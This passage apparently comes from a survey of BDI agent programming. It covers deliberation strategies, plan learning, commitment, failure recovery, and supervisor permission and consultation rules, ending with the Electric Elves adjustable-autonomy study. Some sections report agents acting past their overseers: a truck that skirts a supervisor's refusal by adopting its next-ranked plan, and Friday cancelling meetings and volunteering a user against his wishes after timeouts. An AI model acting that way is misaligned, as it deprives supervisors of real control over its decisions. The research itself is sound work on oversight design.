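In most languages, metaplans control only the choice of plan. Meta-APL also lets programmers control the choice of intention. Leask and Logan argue in *Programming Deliberation Strategies in Meta-APL* that no single deliberation strategy suits every environment, yet BDI languages typically build one into the interpreter. A programmer who wants a different strategy must rewrite selection functions in the interpreter's implementation language, often Java, and the agent's program then doesn't show how the agent will run.

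A meta-APL program contains two kinds of rule. Object rules resemble ordinary plans, and on each cycle they generate every relevant and applicable plan instance. Meta-rules then inspect these instances, adopt some as intentions, and schedule intentions for execution. Three meta-rules are enough to make an agent finish one intention before it begins another. In paraphrase:

```
there is no current intention; p is a plan instance  ->  adopt p
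subgoal g has no adopted plan; p serves g            ->  adopt p
adopted plan p is not waiting for a subgoal          ->  schedule p
```

A truck with these rules would complete its survey before it considered the rescue. This strategy minimises conflicts between intentions, but the truck cannot respond to anything new until the survey is complete. If two other rules replace these, the agent advances all its intentions on every cycle. The truck could then begin the rescue at once, but one intention might drive it east and the other west. A programmer can mark part of a plan as atomic, so that the interpreter runs it without interruption. However, it is hard to foresee every place that needs this, and an agent with too many atomic sections reacts slowly.

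Leask and Logan's own adaptive strategy compares the next steps of the agent's intentions and executes them all unless their effects conflict, in which case it holds some back. The programmer has to list the effect of each external action and state which effects are incompatible. Looking only one step ahead misses conflicts in which one intention undoes something that another needs later, so they sketch an extension that compares all the remaining steps, though they don't claim that it guarantees success. When intentions conflict, the basic version proceeds with the one with the lowest identification number, so the truck might well do the survey before the rescue until someone added a rule about priority.

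The published strategies also choose among applicable plans arbitrarily. Meta-APL lets the programmer specify a better choice, and Leask and Logan note that this could include preferences between plans, but the language has no built-in preferences. They base their case on how short the rules are and do not measure how agents perform under the different strategies. The round-robin rule also has an error as printed. It finds the intention that has waited longest by comparing it with a second intention, so an agent with only one intention would never execute it.

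### Learning when a plan works

All these methods rely on a designer who knows which plan is better in which situation. Singh, Sardiña, Padgham and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn this by trying its plans. They replaced the true-or-false context condition with a decision tree, a series of questions about the state of the world that ends in an estimate of how likely the plan is to succeed. The agent records the state and the outcome each time it uses a plan, and builds the tree from these records. It then selects plans probabilistically, favouring those with higher estimates but occasionally trying the others in case their estimates are wrong.

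A preliminary experiment by Airiau, Padgham and colleagues (2007), in *Incorporating Learning in BDI Agent*, shows the design at its simplest. The agent had 17 plans in a goal-plan tree of depth 4. Six true-or-false attributes described the world, which makes 64 possible states, and actions could fail at random. The researchers set every context condition to true, so the agent began with no guidance about when a plan was suitable. They tracked how often it succeeded, over up to 1,400 instances, under three arrangements:

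- all the decision trees learn at the same time from all the data, and the agent starts using a tree after 100 instances;
- learning proceeds from the bottom up, so that a plan's tree waits until the trees for the plans below it have formed, again with a threshold of 100;
- the agent selects plans according to their estimated frequency of success and starts using a tree after only 5 to 10 instances.

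The second arrangement addresses the problem that a plan high in the goal-plan tree can fail because the agent chose badly further down. For example, a plan might have two subgoals, each with four possible plans, only one of which works. If the agent chooses among these at random, the top plan succeeds on average in only one of 16 attempts, even though it is sound. After ten attempts, there is a 52% chance that it has never succeeded, and a decision tree built from those records would predict failure. After 100 attempts, the chance is below 0.2%. Learning from the bottom up keeps the agent from attributing failures lower down to the top plan, but delays learning about the top plan.

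Singh and colleagues therefore have the agent weigh each tree by a measure of confidence in it. They extended this measure to goals with parameters and to recursive plans, where the number of possible situations can be infinite. They tested the extended measure on an existing program that relies heavily on both. Naive learning failed in some circumstances, as it had in their earlier work, but the improved version learned "relatively well".

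A truck that learned during the hurricane that road travel fails would need to learn the opposite once crews had repaired the roads. In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues propose a new confidence measure that lets the agent rely less on what it has learned when the world changes, and then learn again, in principle any number of times. They demonstrated it on an energy management controller and report that, unlike earlier proposals, it scales well to complex plan libraries.

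Learning of this kind suits simulators and controllers that can tolerate mistakes, since the agent discovers that a plan is bad by running it. If every context condition were set to true, a real truck might have to drive onto weak bridges to learn to avoid them. A designer can instead keep the context condition as a fixed limit and use the learned estimate to rank only the plans that pass it, so that the agent explores only what the designer has allowed. Agiollo and Omicini report more recent proposals that use generative AI in key steps of the cycle, and there too a designer could set fixed limits and let the AI choose within them.

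### Where selection goes wrong

A context condition tests the agent's beliefs, so even a correct condition can admit the wrong plan if a belief is false, such as when a truck believes a collapsed bridge is still standing. The update rule that Bordini and colleagues describe can cause the opposite error, because it treats not seeing something as evidence that it isn't there. A truck that drives out of sight of an intact bridge would stop believing that the bridge is there.

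It also matters when the agent tests a plan's context condition. De Silva and colleagues distinguish languages that test the conditions of all the relevant plans early and store the results, as JACK can, from languages that test an alternative only when the agent needs it. A stored result may be hours old by the time the first plan fails and the agent tries the second. An approach called HTN-acting tests the condition immediately before the plan's first step. Even then, the state of a bridge two hours' drive away can change before the agent reaches it, so the plan needs to test it again on the road.

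Badly written conditions can cause problems even when all the agent's beliefs are true. A condition that is too narrow removes fallbacks, as in the flight example, and one that is too broad allows plans that cannot work. If every plan's condition is too narrow to cover a situation, the agent has no applicable plan.

A goal's coverage can be used to estimate how exposed an agent is to this. Coverage is roughly the share of possible situations in which some plan for the goal is applicable. Suppose a truck can ask about a town only if it has radio contact and can visit only if the road is open. Three of the four combinations leave it with an applicable plan, so if all four are equally likely, coverage is 75%. *Evaluating Coverage Based Intention Selection*, by Waters, Padgham and Sardina, uses coverage to choose between intentions. The agent advances the intention with the lowest coverage first,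 before a change in the world can block it. High coverage does not mean that the plans are good, since Ignore-Response alone gives the goal (task t) a coverage of 100%.

When no plan is applicable, what happens next depends on where the event came from. If a new belief matches no plan, the agent stores the belief and does nothing further. A subgoal without an applicable plan is more serious, because the plan that posted it cannot continue. According to Jason's documentation, the interpreter then removes the failed plan from the intention and creates a new event to report the failure. If the programmer has written a plan for that event, it can clean up and perhaps try again. Otherwise, the interpreter discards the whole intention and prints a warning on the console. A programmer running a simulator may see the warning, but in the field the truck would stop working on its survey while the coordinator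 kept expecting a result.

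## How the agent keeps, repairs and drops its intentions

The interpreter stores each of a truck's intentions as a stack of plans, so when it discards an intention, it discards every plan in the stack. The plan at the bottom addresses the original goal. When a step of that plan posts a subgoal, the interpreter puts the plan it chooses for the subgoal on top, and the plan underneath waits. When the top plan finishes, the interpreter removes it and the plan below continues from its next step.

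Suppose an idle truck adopts survey-12 and decides to visit the town. Its intention grows and shrinks like this:

```
task adopted         survey begins        choosing a route     driving

Optimal-Route
                     Visit                Visit                Visit
Immediate-Response   Immediate-Response   Immediate-Response   Immediate-Response
```

The stack is a path down the goal-plan tree. Logan and colleagues describe progress as a pointer moving along such a path. After an action, the pointer moves to the next step of the same plan, or of the parent plan if the current plan is complete. At a subgoal, the agent must choose a plan before the pointer can move. The truck therefore doesn't decide between Optimal-Route and Heuristic-Route until it needs a route. Choosing late lets the truck use its most recent beliefs, but the truck may also start a plan whose later steps turn out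 to be impossible.

### Three kinds of commitment

Rao and Georgeff distinguish three commitment strategies by what makes an agent give up an intention:

- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved it.
- A single-minded agent also gives up if it comes to believe that the intention is impossible to achieve.
- An open-minded agent gives up for either of those reasons, or because it no longer has the goal.

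If every bridge to the town has collapsed, a blindly committed truck keeps trying to get there, while a single-minded one stops. If the roads are clear but the coordinator withdraws its request after a relief organisation reports on the town, the single-minded truck still drives on, because the survey is neither done nor impossible. A supervisor who wants to be able to recall trucks needs them to be open-minded.

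A programmer can write these strategies into a goal. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) uses the abstract agent language CAN for its formal work. A goal in CAN has the form Goal(φ<sub>s</sub>, φ<sub>f</sub>, P), where P is the program for achieving the goal, φ<sub>s</sub> is the condition for success, and φ<sub>f</sub> is the condition under which the goal is no longer achievable or relevant. The agent stops running P as soon as it believes either condition holds, even if something other than P brought it about. If P ends and neither condition holds, the agent starts P again.

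This makes the agent persistent, but whether it gives up when it should depends on φ<sub>f</sub>. If the designer forgot that a town can be cut off, the truck could repeat a hopeless plan indefinitely.

### How often to reconsider

These strategies specify the conditions that should end an intention, but an agent also has to decide how often to stop and check whether those conditions hold. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles and holes. Holes appear and disappear at random, and the agent scores points by reaching one before it vanishes. Its effectiveness is its score divided by the highest score possible.

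A bold agent in these experiments finished its current plan before it reconsidered, a cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and others fell in between. Kinny and Georgeff controlled the rate of change by running the world's clock faster or slower than the agent's. Their settings ranged from worlds that barely changed while the agent acted to worlds in which holes often vanished before the agent reached them. They also varied how long planning took.

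Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, provided planning took little time, because they abandoned doomed plans and noticed new holes. Agents that reconsidered in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, did better than agents that ignored those events. This supports Rao and Georgeff's proposal to reconsider only after significant changes. However, the agents always noticed such changes because they had perfect knowledge of the grid without spending time to get it, whereas a truck may not learn that a bridge has collapsed until it gets there.

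### What happens when a plan fails

Most BDI agents respond to failure by trying another plan. In CAN, the interpreter collects all the relevant plans for a goal, starts one that is applicable, and keeps the rest as alternatives. Suppose a truck has the goal of finding out about a town and can either visit or ask:

1. The truck starts Visit and keeps Ask as an alternative.
2. Visit posts the subgoal of choosing a route. Optimal-Route fails because it runs out of time, so the truck tries Heuristic-Route, which produces a route.
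3. The truck drives until it reaches a collapsed bridge. The driving step fails, and so does Visit, because a plan needs all its steps to succeed.
4. The truck returns to the alternatives for the original goal. It has radio contact, so Ask is applicable, and it asks a relief organisation.
5. Nobody answers, and Ask fails. No plans remain, so the goal fails. If another plan had posted this goal, that plan would now fail too, and the truck would look for alternatives to it.

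The truck does not go back to step 2 and choose another route, even if a detour exists, because the subgoal of choosing a route succeeded and CAN's rules discard a subgoal's alternatives once it succeeds. To let the truck try detours, a designer has to make driving a subgoal with its own alternative plans, or have the truck attempt Visit again.

*Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) reports that the language Jason does not retry a failed goal by default, whereas CAN does, following the usual behaviour of systems such as JACK. Retrying makes an agent more robust but multiplies the possible runs that a tester must consider. An agent that could create new plans would have a further option at step 5.

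### Repairing a plan before it fails

After a plan fails, the agent has to start the next one from whatever state the failure left it in. By step 4, the truck has used fuel and time, and it may be stranded or damaged. *Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans* (White, Tate and Rovatsos, 2017) therefore proposes an approach called CAMP-BDI, in which agents look for threats to their plans and repair the plans before they fail.

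In the CAMP-BDI example, a truck is travelling from A to M, but the last stretch of road, from F to M, has flooded. A reactive truck drives to F, fails, and has to backtrack. A CAMP-BDI truck checks the rest of its plan as it drives, so it can change its route before the detour becomes long.

The agent needs a description of each of its capabilities. The description gives the activity's goal, preconditions and effects, and a confidence function that uses the agent's beliefs to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the activity is to succeed. A precondition can rule out a road that is completely flooded, but if designers ruled out every circumstance that might cause trouble, the activity would be almost unusable. The confidence function covers the less certain cases, such as a partly flooded road.

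The agent works through the plan in order, adding each activity's expected effects to its beliefs before it estimates its confidence in the next. It can then use either the lowest confidence or an average as the confidence of the whole plan. If three activities have confidences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the minimum is 0.3 and the simple average is 0.7, so an agent that repairs any plan below 0.5 would repair this one only if it used the minimum. White and colleagues also suggest weighting earlier activities more heavily, because the agent knows less about the conditions it will meet later. With their sample weights, this plan scores about 0.79, so the agent would be even slower to react to a flood at the end of its route, the kind of threat in their own example.

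If the agent has not yet chosen a plan for a subgoal, it uses the confidence of the best plan it could select, or zero if it could select none. When a truck depends on another agent, such as a bulldozer that clears roads, that agent supplies its own estimate.

In a simulated logistics domain, White and colleagues compared CAMP-BDI agents with agents that replanned only after a failure. The CAMP-BDI agents achieved more of their goals when failures could have debilitating effects. As those effects became more likely, the CAMP-BDI agents also needed fewer planner calls per goal achieved. The experiment supports trying to prevent failures that have serious effects, which is what the approach was built to do. The approach relies on good confidence estimates, and for the most basic activities a programmer has to supply the function that estimates confidence, based on experience or past records.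 White and colleagues recommend combining the approach with reactive recovery, since some failures will always be unexpected.

### How intentions interfere with each other

A plan can also fail because of something else the agent is doing. TIGER largely avoids this by limiting each vehicle to one active task. Suppose a truck without this limit had to visit one town to the east and another to the west, with enough fuel to reach either but not both. If it alternated between the two intentions, it might drive back and forth until the tank was empty. It could complete both visits by refuelling first, but neither visit on its own requires it.

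Work on one intention can also advance another. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of two office tasks that both end by submitting an invoice to the same office. An agent could pause the task that reaches this step first, and then submit once for both.

Logan and colleagues call the general problem of choosing which plan to use for each goal or subgoal, and which intention to advance now, the intention progression problem. They represent the agent's intentions as a set *T* of goal-plan trees and its current position in each tree as a set *S* of pointers. A solution is a rule Π(*T*, *S*) that picks one pointer to advance on each cycle to maximise some measure of utility. The measure might be based on how many goals the agent achieves, their priorities, or how many it achieves by their deadlines. Because the definition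 doesn't specify the measure, two agents with the same plans could have different correct solutions.

Scheduling intentions without conflicts is hard because there are so many possible orderings of their steps. Two intentions of ten steps each can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and three such intentions in more than five trillion, even before the agent considers alternative plans. Searching all of these would bring back the delays of conventional planning.

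In 2017, Logan and colleagues found that BDI languages mostly used simple methods such as round robin to select which intention to pursue next, or left the problem to programmers. Researchers had proposed better methods, including random sampling of possible futures, but used different formats and terms, so Logan and colleagues called for a competition with shared problems. The International Intention Progression Competition now maintains a list of such problems. *The Intention Progression Problem* (2026), a research outline, still treats how to extend Gwendolen, a BDI language, to reason about which intention to select as an open question.

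### Choosing among whole futures

Leask, Alechina and Logan propose a model called GROVE (Goals Reified Over Valid Executions) in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*. In this model, an agent compares complete possible futures to decide together which goals to pursue, which plans to use and which step to take next.

In GROVE, a trace is one way of carrying out a goal from beginning to end, with a plan chosen for every subgoal. The agent combines traces for different goals into interleavings, and discards any that it could not carry out given its current beliefs or in which one step destroys a condition that a later step needs. It ranks the rest using a preference relation supplied by the designer, and executes the next step of one that no other outranks. It then adds this step to a history, updates its beliefs and goals, and repeats the process, considering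 only interleavings that extend this history.

The truck with too little fuel would choose to refuel if refuelling were among its goals or plans, because only an interleaving that begins with refuelling reaches both towns. GROVE also has no separate rule for when to drop an intention. If a new emergency makes a different future preferable, the agent takes its next step from that future, even if it has already made progress on something else. When its goals change, the agent disregards as little of its history as it can, to avoid repeating work.

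Keeping a history lets an agent resume an interrupted plan. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, compares its model with an earlier one in which an agent drops a goal when its plan becomes impossible, and restarts the plan from the beginning if it later readopts the goal. If a road closed after a truck had loaded supplies, the earlier kind of agent would go back to the loading step when the road reopened, whereas a GROVE agent could start driving. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) addresses a similar question for newer agents that work by calling software tools. It represents an agent's run as a graph of subgoals with their stored results and costs, to work out which results the agent can reuse after a user changes their mind.

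The full version of GROVE assumes that the agent can generate and compare every interleaving on every cycle. That is exactly the kind of computation that Bratman and colleagues introduced intentions to avoid. Leask therefore also describes a bounded version, which samples interleavings at random and follows the best one it finds. The agent has a budget of *b* steps to examine on each cycle, so if an interleaving has *l* steps on average, it can sample *b*/*l* of them. If a random interleaving has probability *p* of being both free of conflicts and good enough, the chance of finding at least one is:

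1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*b*/*l*</sup>

To estimate *p*, Leask assumes that conflicts arise only when two "critical" steps are next to each other, and that these steps fall at random. The thesis's formula for the share of interleavings without conflicts contains a mistake, because it counts the orders of the ordinary steps in the total but not among the conflict-free cases. Counting them in both gives a share of C(*n* + 1, *k*) / C(*n* + *k*, *k*) for *n* ordinary and *k* critical steps, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 20 ordinary steps and 3 critical ones, this is 1,330/1,771, or about 75%. If "good enough" means the top 5% of the conflict-free interleavings, *p* is about 0.038. An agent that can examine 1,150 steps can sample 50 interleavings of 23 steps each, which gives it an 85% chance of success. Examining twice as many steps raises this to 98%.

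These figures hold only if conflicts are scattered at random, which real conflicts often are not. If two trucks' errands all crossed the same bridge, for example, they would conflict only at the bridge. The guarantee also applies only to a single cycle. An agent that took a fresh sample each cycle could keep switching between plans of similar value, so Leask suggests keeping the best interleaving from the previous cycle and replacing it only with a better one. This gives the agent something much like an intention in Bratman's sense. Leask supports the model with proofs and worked examples, not measurements of a running agent.

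### Why deleting an intention is not enough

After an agent decides to give up a task, the interpreter's simplest option is to delete the intention, but this can leave the agent with false beliefs. In TIGER, the Immediate-Response plan begins by removing the belief (available) and adding (doing survey-12). If the interpreter deletes the intention while the truck is driving, those changes remain, and the truck can only delay or ignore what the coordinator sends it until another plan corrects its beliefs.

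Deleting a task partway through can also leave the world outside the agent in a bad state. A truck that deletes an evacuation task halfway through may have passengers on board and a shelter expecting them. Harland and colleagues therefore distinguish dropping a task, which means ceasing to execute it, from aborting it, which lets the agent clean up first. Dropping is appropriate when the agent has achieved the goal, when the goal has become irrelevant, or when an emergency leaves no time to clean up.

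To make cleaning up possible, the designer can attach an abort-method to a plan. This is a small program that the agent runs if it has to abandon the plan. For Immediate-Response, it might be:

```
-(doing t); (report-unfinished t); +(available)
```

The truck reports to the coordinator before it becomes available, so that it does not receive a new task while the coordinator still lists the old one.

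An abort-method moves the agent forward to a stable state and recovers resources where it can, rather than simply reversing what the agent has done. A truck cannot recover fuel it has burned, for example, and driving passengers back to a flooded village would be worse than taking them to the nearest safe place.

### The order of cleaning up

Thangarajah, Harland and their colleagues illustrate the procedure with Alice, an office worker whose software assistant, CALO, helps her submit a paper to a conference. CALO has obtained a paper number from the company's registry and asked Alice's manager for clearance to publish. While it waits for an answer and tracks her progress on the paper, Alice learns that she can't attend, and tells it to abort the submission. CALO then works upwards from the innermost plans:

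1. It cancels the clearance request, which is the abort-method of the plan for obtaining clearance.
2. It drops the goals of obtaining clearance and tracking the paper.
3. It cancels the paper number, which is the abort-method of the submission plan.
4. It drops the goal of supporting the submission.

If CALO dropped the submission plan first, it would also lose the unfinished plans inside it and any cleanup they still had to do. The user's manager might then spend time reviewing a paper that nobody intended to submit.

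Aborting a plan is different from aborting its goal. If Alice were promoted and no longer needed her manager's approval, CALO would abort its plan for obtaining clearance and cancel the request, but keep the goal. It could use another plan that only requires it to register a form. If Alice cancelled the goal itself, CALO would not look for another plan.

A failure starts with a step and may pass up the tree, from a plan to its goal and then to the plan above. An order to abort starts with a goal or plan and passes down to everything running beneath it, although the agent then cleans up from the bottom up. If a plan needs both of two parallel branches and one fails, the agent has to abort the other, because the plan can no longer succeed.

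An agent may not stop at once when a person tells it to abort. Harland and colleagues treat a primitive action as indivisible, so the agent finishes any action it has begun, and an abort-method can itself pursue goals and choose plans. They assume that these methods always finish and never fail. In practice, if a method fails and the designer has provided nothing else, the agent stops executing it, which may leave the problems the method was meant to prevent.

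### Pausing a task and returning to it

Often the agent only needs to suspend a task. TIGER's plan Resolve-by-Delay, for example, pauses a survey to free a busy vehicle. Thangarajah and colleagues list other reasons to suspend a task, including a resource shortage and a temporary lack of an applicable plan.

Suspension takes two passes through the tree. First, the agent marks the task and everything running beneath it as inactive, so that nothing continues while the agent decides what to do. Then it suspends each goal and plan from the top down, running any suspend-method the designer has attached. For example, when a truck suspends a survey, the suspend-method might release a staging base that another vehicle could use. The agent works downwards because a plan's suspend-method may abort everything below it, and suspending those parts first would be wasted effort.

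When the agent suspends a task, it can attach a condition for reconsidering it, such as the end of the rescue that interrupted the task. When the condition becomes true, the agent can resume the task or abort it. Aborting the survey would make more sense if, for example, the coordinator had already sent another truck. If the agent resumes, by default it checks each plan's in-condition, which must hold for as long as the plan runs. If Visit requires an open road and the road has closed, the truck aborts Visit and looks for another plan. Otherwise, it continues from where it stopped. A resume-method can replace this default and restore what the truck gave up, for example by reserving the base again.

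Harland and colleagues show how to translate all this into ordinary plans with triggers and context conditions, so designers could add it to languages like AgentSpeak. They tested a prototype of the translation on Alice's scenario, but left proofs of its properties to future work. Existing languages had fewer of these features. Jason and Jadex, another BDI platform, could suspend and resume goals, but they had no suspend- or resume-methods and simply dropped any goal they aborted.

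The procedure also does not specify when an agent should abort or suspend a task. GROVE addresses this but has no clean-up methods yet. Leask proposes adding them to GROVE's traces, which would let an agent consider the effort of cleaning up before deciding to abandon a task.

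## When the agent must ask a person

A supervisor may not want an agent, such as a truck, to decide on its own to abandon a task. SRI built TIGER to test a framework called TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), in which Myers and Morley provide two kinds of rule that give the supervisor control over such decisions. A permission requirement makes the agent seek approval before any action of a certain class, such as abandoning a survey. A consultation requirement passes a class of decisions to the supervisor, such as where to put a staging base.

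A permission requirement lets the agent decide what to propose and the supervisor only answers yes or no, whereas a consultation requirement has her make the choice. A yes or no is quicker to give, but a series of them can take longer than one choice. Suppose a truck can ask any of eight relief organisations about a town, but needs permission to contact each one. If the supervisor rejects the first seven, she has to answer eight requests before the truck contacts the organisation she had in mind. With a consultation requirement, she could name it at once.

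*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the user's role, which changes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer as the agent's autonomy increases. The consultant and approver roles correspond roughly to TRAC's two kinds of rule. In TRAC, the level can vary between decisions made by the same agent, so one supervisor can be a consultant on staging bases, an approver of abandoned surveys and an observer of everything else.

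### What a rule covers

A permission requirement has two parts, an agent context and an activity specification. The agent context describes the state the agent must be in for the rule to apply, and can include conditions on the agent's beliefs, on its goals or the event it is responding to, and on the plans it is executing. The activity specification picks out a class of plan instances by their labels. Myers and Morley define it as ⟨*F*<sup>+</sup>, *F*<sup>−</sup>, *R*, φ⟩, where *F*<sup>+</sup> is the set of features a plan must have, *F*<sup>−</sup> the set it must lack, *R* a set of roles, and φ a condition on the values that fill those roles. Whenever the agent's state matches the context, the agent needs approval for any action that matches the specification.

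One of their examples requires permission to abandon surveys that the operations manager has requested. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
agent context
  desire:      (achieve (survey-request location.1 priority.1 OpsManager))

permission-constrained activity
  feature:     Abandon
  role:        Current-Task
  constraint:  the type of Current-Task is survey
```

Since location.1 and priority.1 are variables, the rule applies to any town and any priority. OpsManager is a constant, so a truck can abandon a survey it is doing for anyone else without asking.

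Suppose survey-12 came from the operations manager. If the truck is going to abandon the survey because the road is blocked, it is still acting on the manager's request, so the context matches and it must ask. A medical emergency is less clear. In 2001, Myers and Morley defined the desire in an agent context as the goal or event that motivates the action. Here the emergency motivates the truck to abandon the survey, so on a strict reading it doesn't have to ask.

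Their 2002 version lets a rule refer to the goal for which the interpreter is choosing a plan, that goal and those above it in the goal-plan tree, or any goal the agent has. The widest setting would cover the emergency, but it would also make a truck with a pending survey for the operations manager ask unnecessarily before it abandoned a survey for somebody else. A constraint on who requested Current-Task would avoid both problems.

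A consultation requirement combines an agent context with a role. For example, a truck might have to consult its supervisor about staging bases when it is in radio contact. Here the context is the belief (in-radio-contact) and the role is Staging-Base. When out of contact, the truck chooses the base itself. Because a requirement specifies a role, the definition covers only choices of values for variables. Myers and Morley also want supervisors to be able to require consultation about how to respond when a survey fails, but that is a choice between plans, which their formal definition does not cover. In 2001, they reported only permission requirements as working in TIGER.

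### When the supervisor refuses

TIGER enforces permission requirements with metaplans. The interpreter finds and ranks the applicable plans as usual, then checks the highest-ranked plan against the rules. If the plan needs permission, the agent asks its supervisor. If the supervisor refuses, the interpreter checks the next plan, continuing until it finds one it may use or has none left.

Suppose the truck must ask before abandoning survey-12, and an emergency occurs:

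| Rank | Plan | Needs permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abandon the survey and respond | Yes | The supervisor refuses |
| 2 | Postpone the survey and respond | No | The truck starts this plan |
| 3 | Ignore the emergency | No | The interpreter never reaches this plan |

If the supervisor refused because she needed the survey that day, she did not get what she wanted, because her refusal ruled out only one plan and the truck adopted its second choice without asking. To keep the truck on the survey, she would also have needed rules about postponing it and transferring it to the coordinator. These would have to be separate, because a plan matches an activity specification only if it has all the required features.

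If every plan needed permission and she refused them all, the truck would have no response to the emergency and would carry on with the survey. Refusing every plan does more damage when the goal is a step in a larger plan. The interpreter checks the rules each time it selects a plan, so the truck may be halfway through an evacuation before it reaches the step that needs approval.

### Free to act by default

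Because TRAC agents decide alone by default, a supervisor who forgets to write a rule gives her agent freedom she did not intend. If agents asked by default, the same mistake would lead to an unnecessary question. The permissive default suits a disaster in which one person directs many vehicles and most of their decisions are routine. It is riskier for actions that nobody can undo, and a designer could write a broad rule before the mission begins that requires permission for those actions alone.

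The default also means a TRAC agent never asks just because it is unsure. Myers and Morley leave control over autonomy entirely to the supervisor. They suggest, as future work, that an agent might start a discussion when following its supervisor's guidance would interfere with its goals.

Myers and Morley noted in 2002 that rules of this type cannot conflict with one another. Each rule can only add occasions when the agent must ask, so if two apply at once, the agent can obey both. But every added rule brings more questions for the supervisor, who may be busy or out of reach.

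### When nobody answers

Myers and Morley specify what the agent does after approval and after refusal, but not what it does if no answer comes. A truck that waits indefinitely may leave an injured person without help. If it treats silence as refusal, it moves on to a plan it ranked lower, perhaps for good reason. If it treats silence as approval, the rule has no effect whenever the supervisor is too busy to answer.

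*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants for a research group at the University of Southern California. Each user had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer the user for presentations and order lunch. Its most frequent and most difficult decision was whether the user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but waiting for the user's answer could keep everyone else at the meeting waiting.

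The first version learned from its user's choices. It built one decision tree to predict what the user would do, and another to predict whether the user wanted to make the decision personally. When the second tree indicated that it should ask, Friday waited for as long as it took, and colleagues sat in meeting rooms for answers that never came. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock, it made some serious mistakes:

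- Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
- Friday delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Friday volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he did not want to give, after it had again overgeneralised and run out of time.

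The time limit contributed to the second and fourth mistakes. Taking back a decision after a fixed wait is safe only if the agent can make the decision well, and Friday had often asked a person because it could not. In the other two mistakes, which did not involve silence, Friday applied a learned rule without accounting for how much harm a wrong cancellation or a long series of delays would do.

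### How long to wait

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that each give someone the decision or allow more time for it. They write H when the human has control, A when the agent does, and D for a change in the team's arrangements, such as delaying the meeting. In H(5)A, the agent gives the human five minutes and then decides for itself. In HDA, it asks the human, delays the meeting if no answer comes, and decides only if the extra time also runs out.

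The value of a strategy depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the human is likely to answer, and what it costs the team to wait. If the agent asks and takes the decision back after a time *T*, the expected value is:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *P*(*t*) [*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + [*Q*<sub>A</sub> − *W*(*T*)] ∫<sub>*T*</sub><sup>∞</sup> *P*(*t*) d*t*

*Q*<sub>H</sub> and *Q*<sub>A</sub> are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and both are constant in this simple version. *P*(*t*) is the probability density of the human answering at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) is the penalty for waiting until then. The first integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the rest covers those in which the agent has to decide.

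Suppose the human is equally likely to answer in any minute, at an average rate λ, and waiting becomes costlier by the minute. Setting the derivative of the expected value to zero then gives the best time to take the decision back:

*W*′(*T*) = λ(*Q*<sub>H</sub> − *Q*<sub>A</sub>)

The agent should stop waiting once the loss from another minute's delay exceeds the chance of an answer in that minute multiplied by how much better the human's decision would be. For example, suppose a supervisor's decision is worth 10 units, the truck's is worth 4, and waiting *t* minutes loses 0.1*t*² units. If she answers in five minutes on average, her response rate λ is 0.2 per minute and the truck should wait six minutes. If she takes an hour on average, it should wait only half a minute. Response times varied this much among Electric Elves users, who took about five minutes to answer a message on their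 workstations, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation.

If the cost of waiting rises at a steady rate, there is no such turning point. Scerri and colleagues show that an agent that was right to ask should then keep waiting, because its reasons for asking remain as good as they were at the start.

A D step can make a longer wait worthwhile. After six minutes, the truck could tell the coordinator that it will be late. If this reduces the harm from each further minute to what it was five minutes earlier, the truck can wait five minutes more. With the figures above, the extra time is worth about 1.8 units, so the truck should send the message if the disruption to others is less than that. A D step gains little if the supervisor is about to answer or is very unlikely to answer.

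Scerri and colleagues prove that no strategy is best in every situation. A simple one-step strategy is sometimes better than an elaborate one, and an agent that always used the same strategy would occasionally do very badly. Friday therefore worked out its strategies with a Markov decision process. This is a model of possible states, actions, probabilities and rewards, which a standard algorithm uses to find the best action in each state. The model for one meeting had 2,800 states. The penalty for delaying a meeting grew with each delay, and the model effectively ruled out a fourth.

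Users could also set fixed limits on these calculations, such as prohibiting Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime, or requiring it to leave the decision to them if they were in their office when a meeting was due to start. The algorithm then found the best strategy within these limits. It also avoided actions that could later leave it with no permitted action. TRAC's permission requirements are similar limits, so a designer could combine them with a calculation of how long to wait for each answer.

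### Electric Elves in use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agent usually made at least half of the delays on its own. The group also used the agents to choose speakers for its research meetings, collecting bids that showed who was able and willing to present. The agents chose the speaker in five of the seven reported cases. A person chose in the other two because of unusual circumstances, such as a visitor's first talk.

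After the switch to the new method, the agents did not repeat any of the four serious mistakes, and users sent each other very few emails to say they were running late. These results come from everyday use rather than a laboratory, which makes them more convincing than most evidence about adjustable autonomy. But the users belonged to the group developing the system, and the old and new versions did not run side by side. The figures also measure how often Friday acted alone, but not how often the user would have decided differently.

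Some users began arriving a minute or two early, in case Friday classed them as late and delayed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because Friday tracked their location and posted it on a web page.

### Which tasks to accept

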